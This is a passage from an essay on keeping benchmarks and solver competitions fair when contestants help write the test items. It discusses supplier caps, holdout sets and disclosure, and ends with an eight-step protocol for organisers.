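| Leave-own-items-out score | π, which becomes zero for a party's own items | Rivals' choices and differences in difficulty |
| Disclosure | Nothing | The whole selection effect |

A cap limits the gain in proportion to the share of items supplied. An X specialist that writes the whole test and chooses four X items for every Y item gains 18 points. If it supplies only a share c of the items and the rest are evenly mixed, it gains 18 × c points. Under the SAT Competition's limit of 14 problems out of 400, the gain would be 0.6 points. If six members of one team each supplied 14, the gain would be 3.8 points, so a cap should apply to the whole team.

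Balanced authorship works best when all parties contribute and have different strengths. If three of four teams use similar methods, giving each team a quarter of the test still gives those methods three quarters of the influence. An organiser could balance the methods instead of the teams, but teams would then have a reason to argue about which method they use.

Compulsory answering matters most in exams and forecasting tournaments, where people can otherwise answer different sets of questions. It doesn't correct bias in the list of questions itself. In the SAT Competition, every solver already attempts every problem, so the remaining concern is who supplied the problems.

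A holdout set changes s instead of the choice of items. One track of the 2020 SAT Competition allowed almost any kind of solver, including one that looked up stored solutions, so Froleyks and colleagues used only new problems in that track. This removed the benefit of storing old solutions, but the new problems could still have favoured one team.

A holdout set has to be large and randomly chosen to be a useful check. If a model scores around 50%, its score on 100 held-out items has a standard error of 5 points. Even if the comparison set of other items were very large, the organiser could only just detect a 10-point advantage from having seen those other items. Random selection makes the two sets equally hard on average, so a gap between their scores is easier to interpret than FrontierMath's was.

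Disclosure does not change the score. If a company reveals that it wrote 40% of a test, readers still need separate results for each supplier's questions to judge how this affected the score. But a company that has to publish its role may decide to take a smaller one. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from other industries that disclosing the terms of an audit may improve its quality when the client pays the auditor.

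### A protocol for using contestants' expertise

An organiser who needs the contestants' knowledge could combine these safeguards as follows:

1. Before entries open, ask likely contestants and users which kinds of problem matter, and publish their arguments. People with no stake then decide how much of the test each kind should fill.
2. Draw the authors by lot from a list of qualified outsiders. Publish their financial ties, pay them a fixed fee and agree on a cooling-off period.
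3. Ask contestants for raw material, such as data, failure reports or descriptions of difficult cases. The outside authors use it to write new items, without telling contestants which material they chose.
4. If only a contestant can write certain items, accept them separately. Cap the share from each organisation, draw at random from what it submits, and keep at least half the test for outside authors.
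5. Have contestants lock their systems before anyone shows them the items. Every contestant then answers every item. If earlier access is unavoidable, withhold at least 100 items at random.
6. Let contestants report faulty items, with reasons. An outside author who doesn't know how each contestant answered decides whether to remove an item, and removes it for everyone.
7. Announce the scoring method before the test. If there are enough items from outside authors, rank the contestants on those alone. Otherwise, estimate strength, difficulty and a separate own-item bonus for each contestant.
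8. Publish every contestant's results on every supplier's items, so that anyone can recalculate the ranking without a particular supplier.
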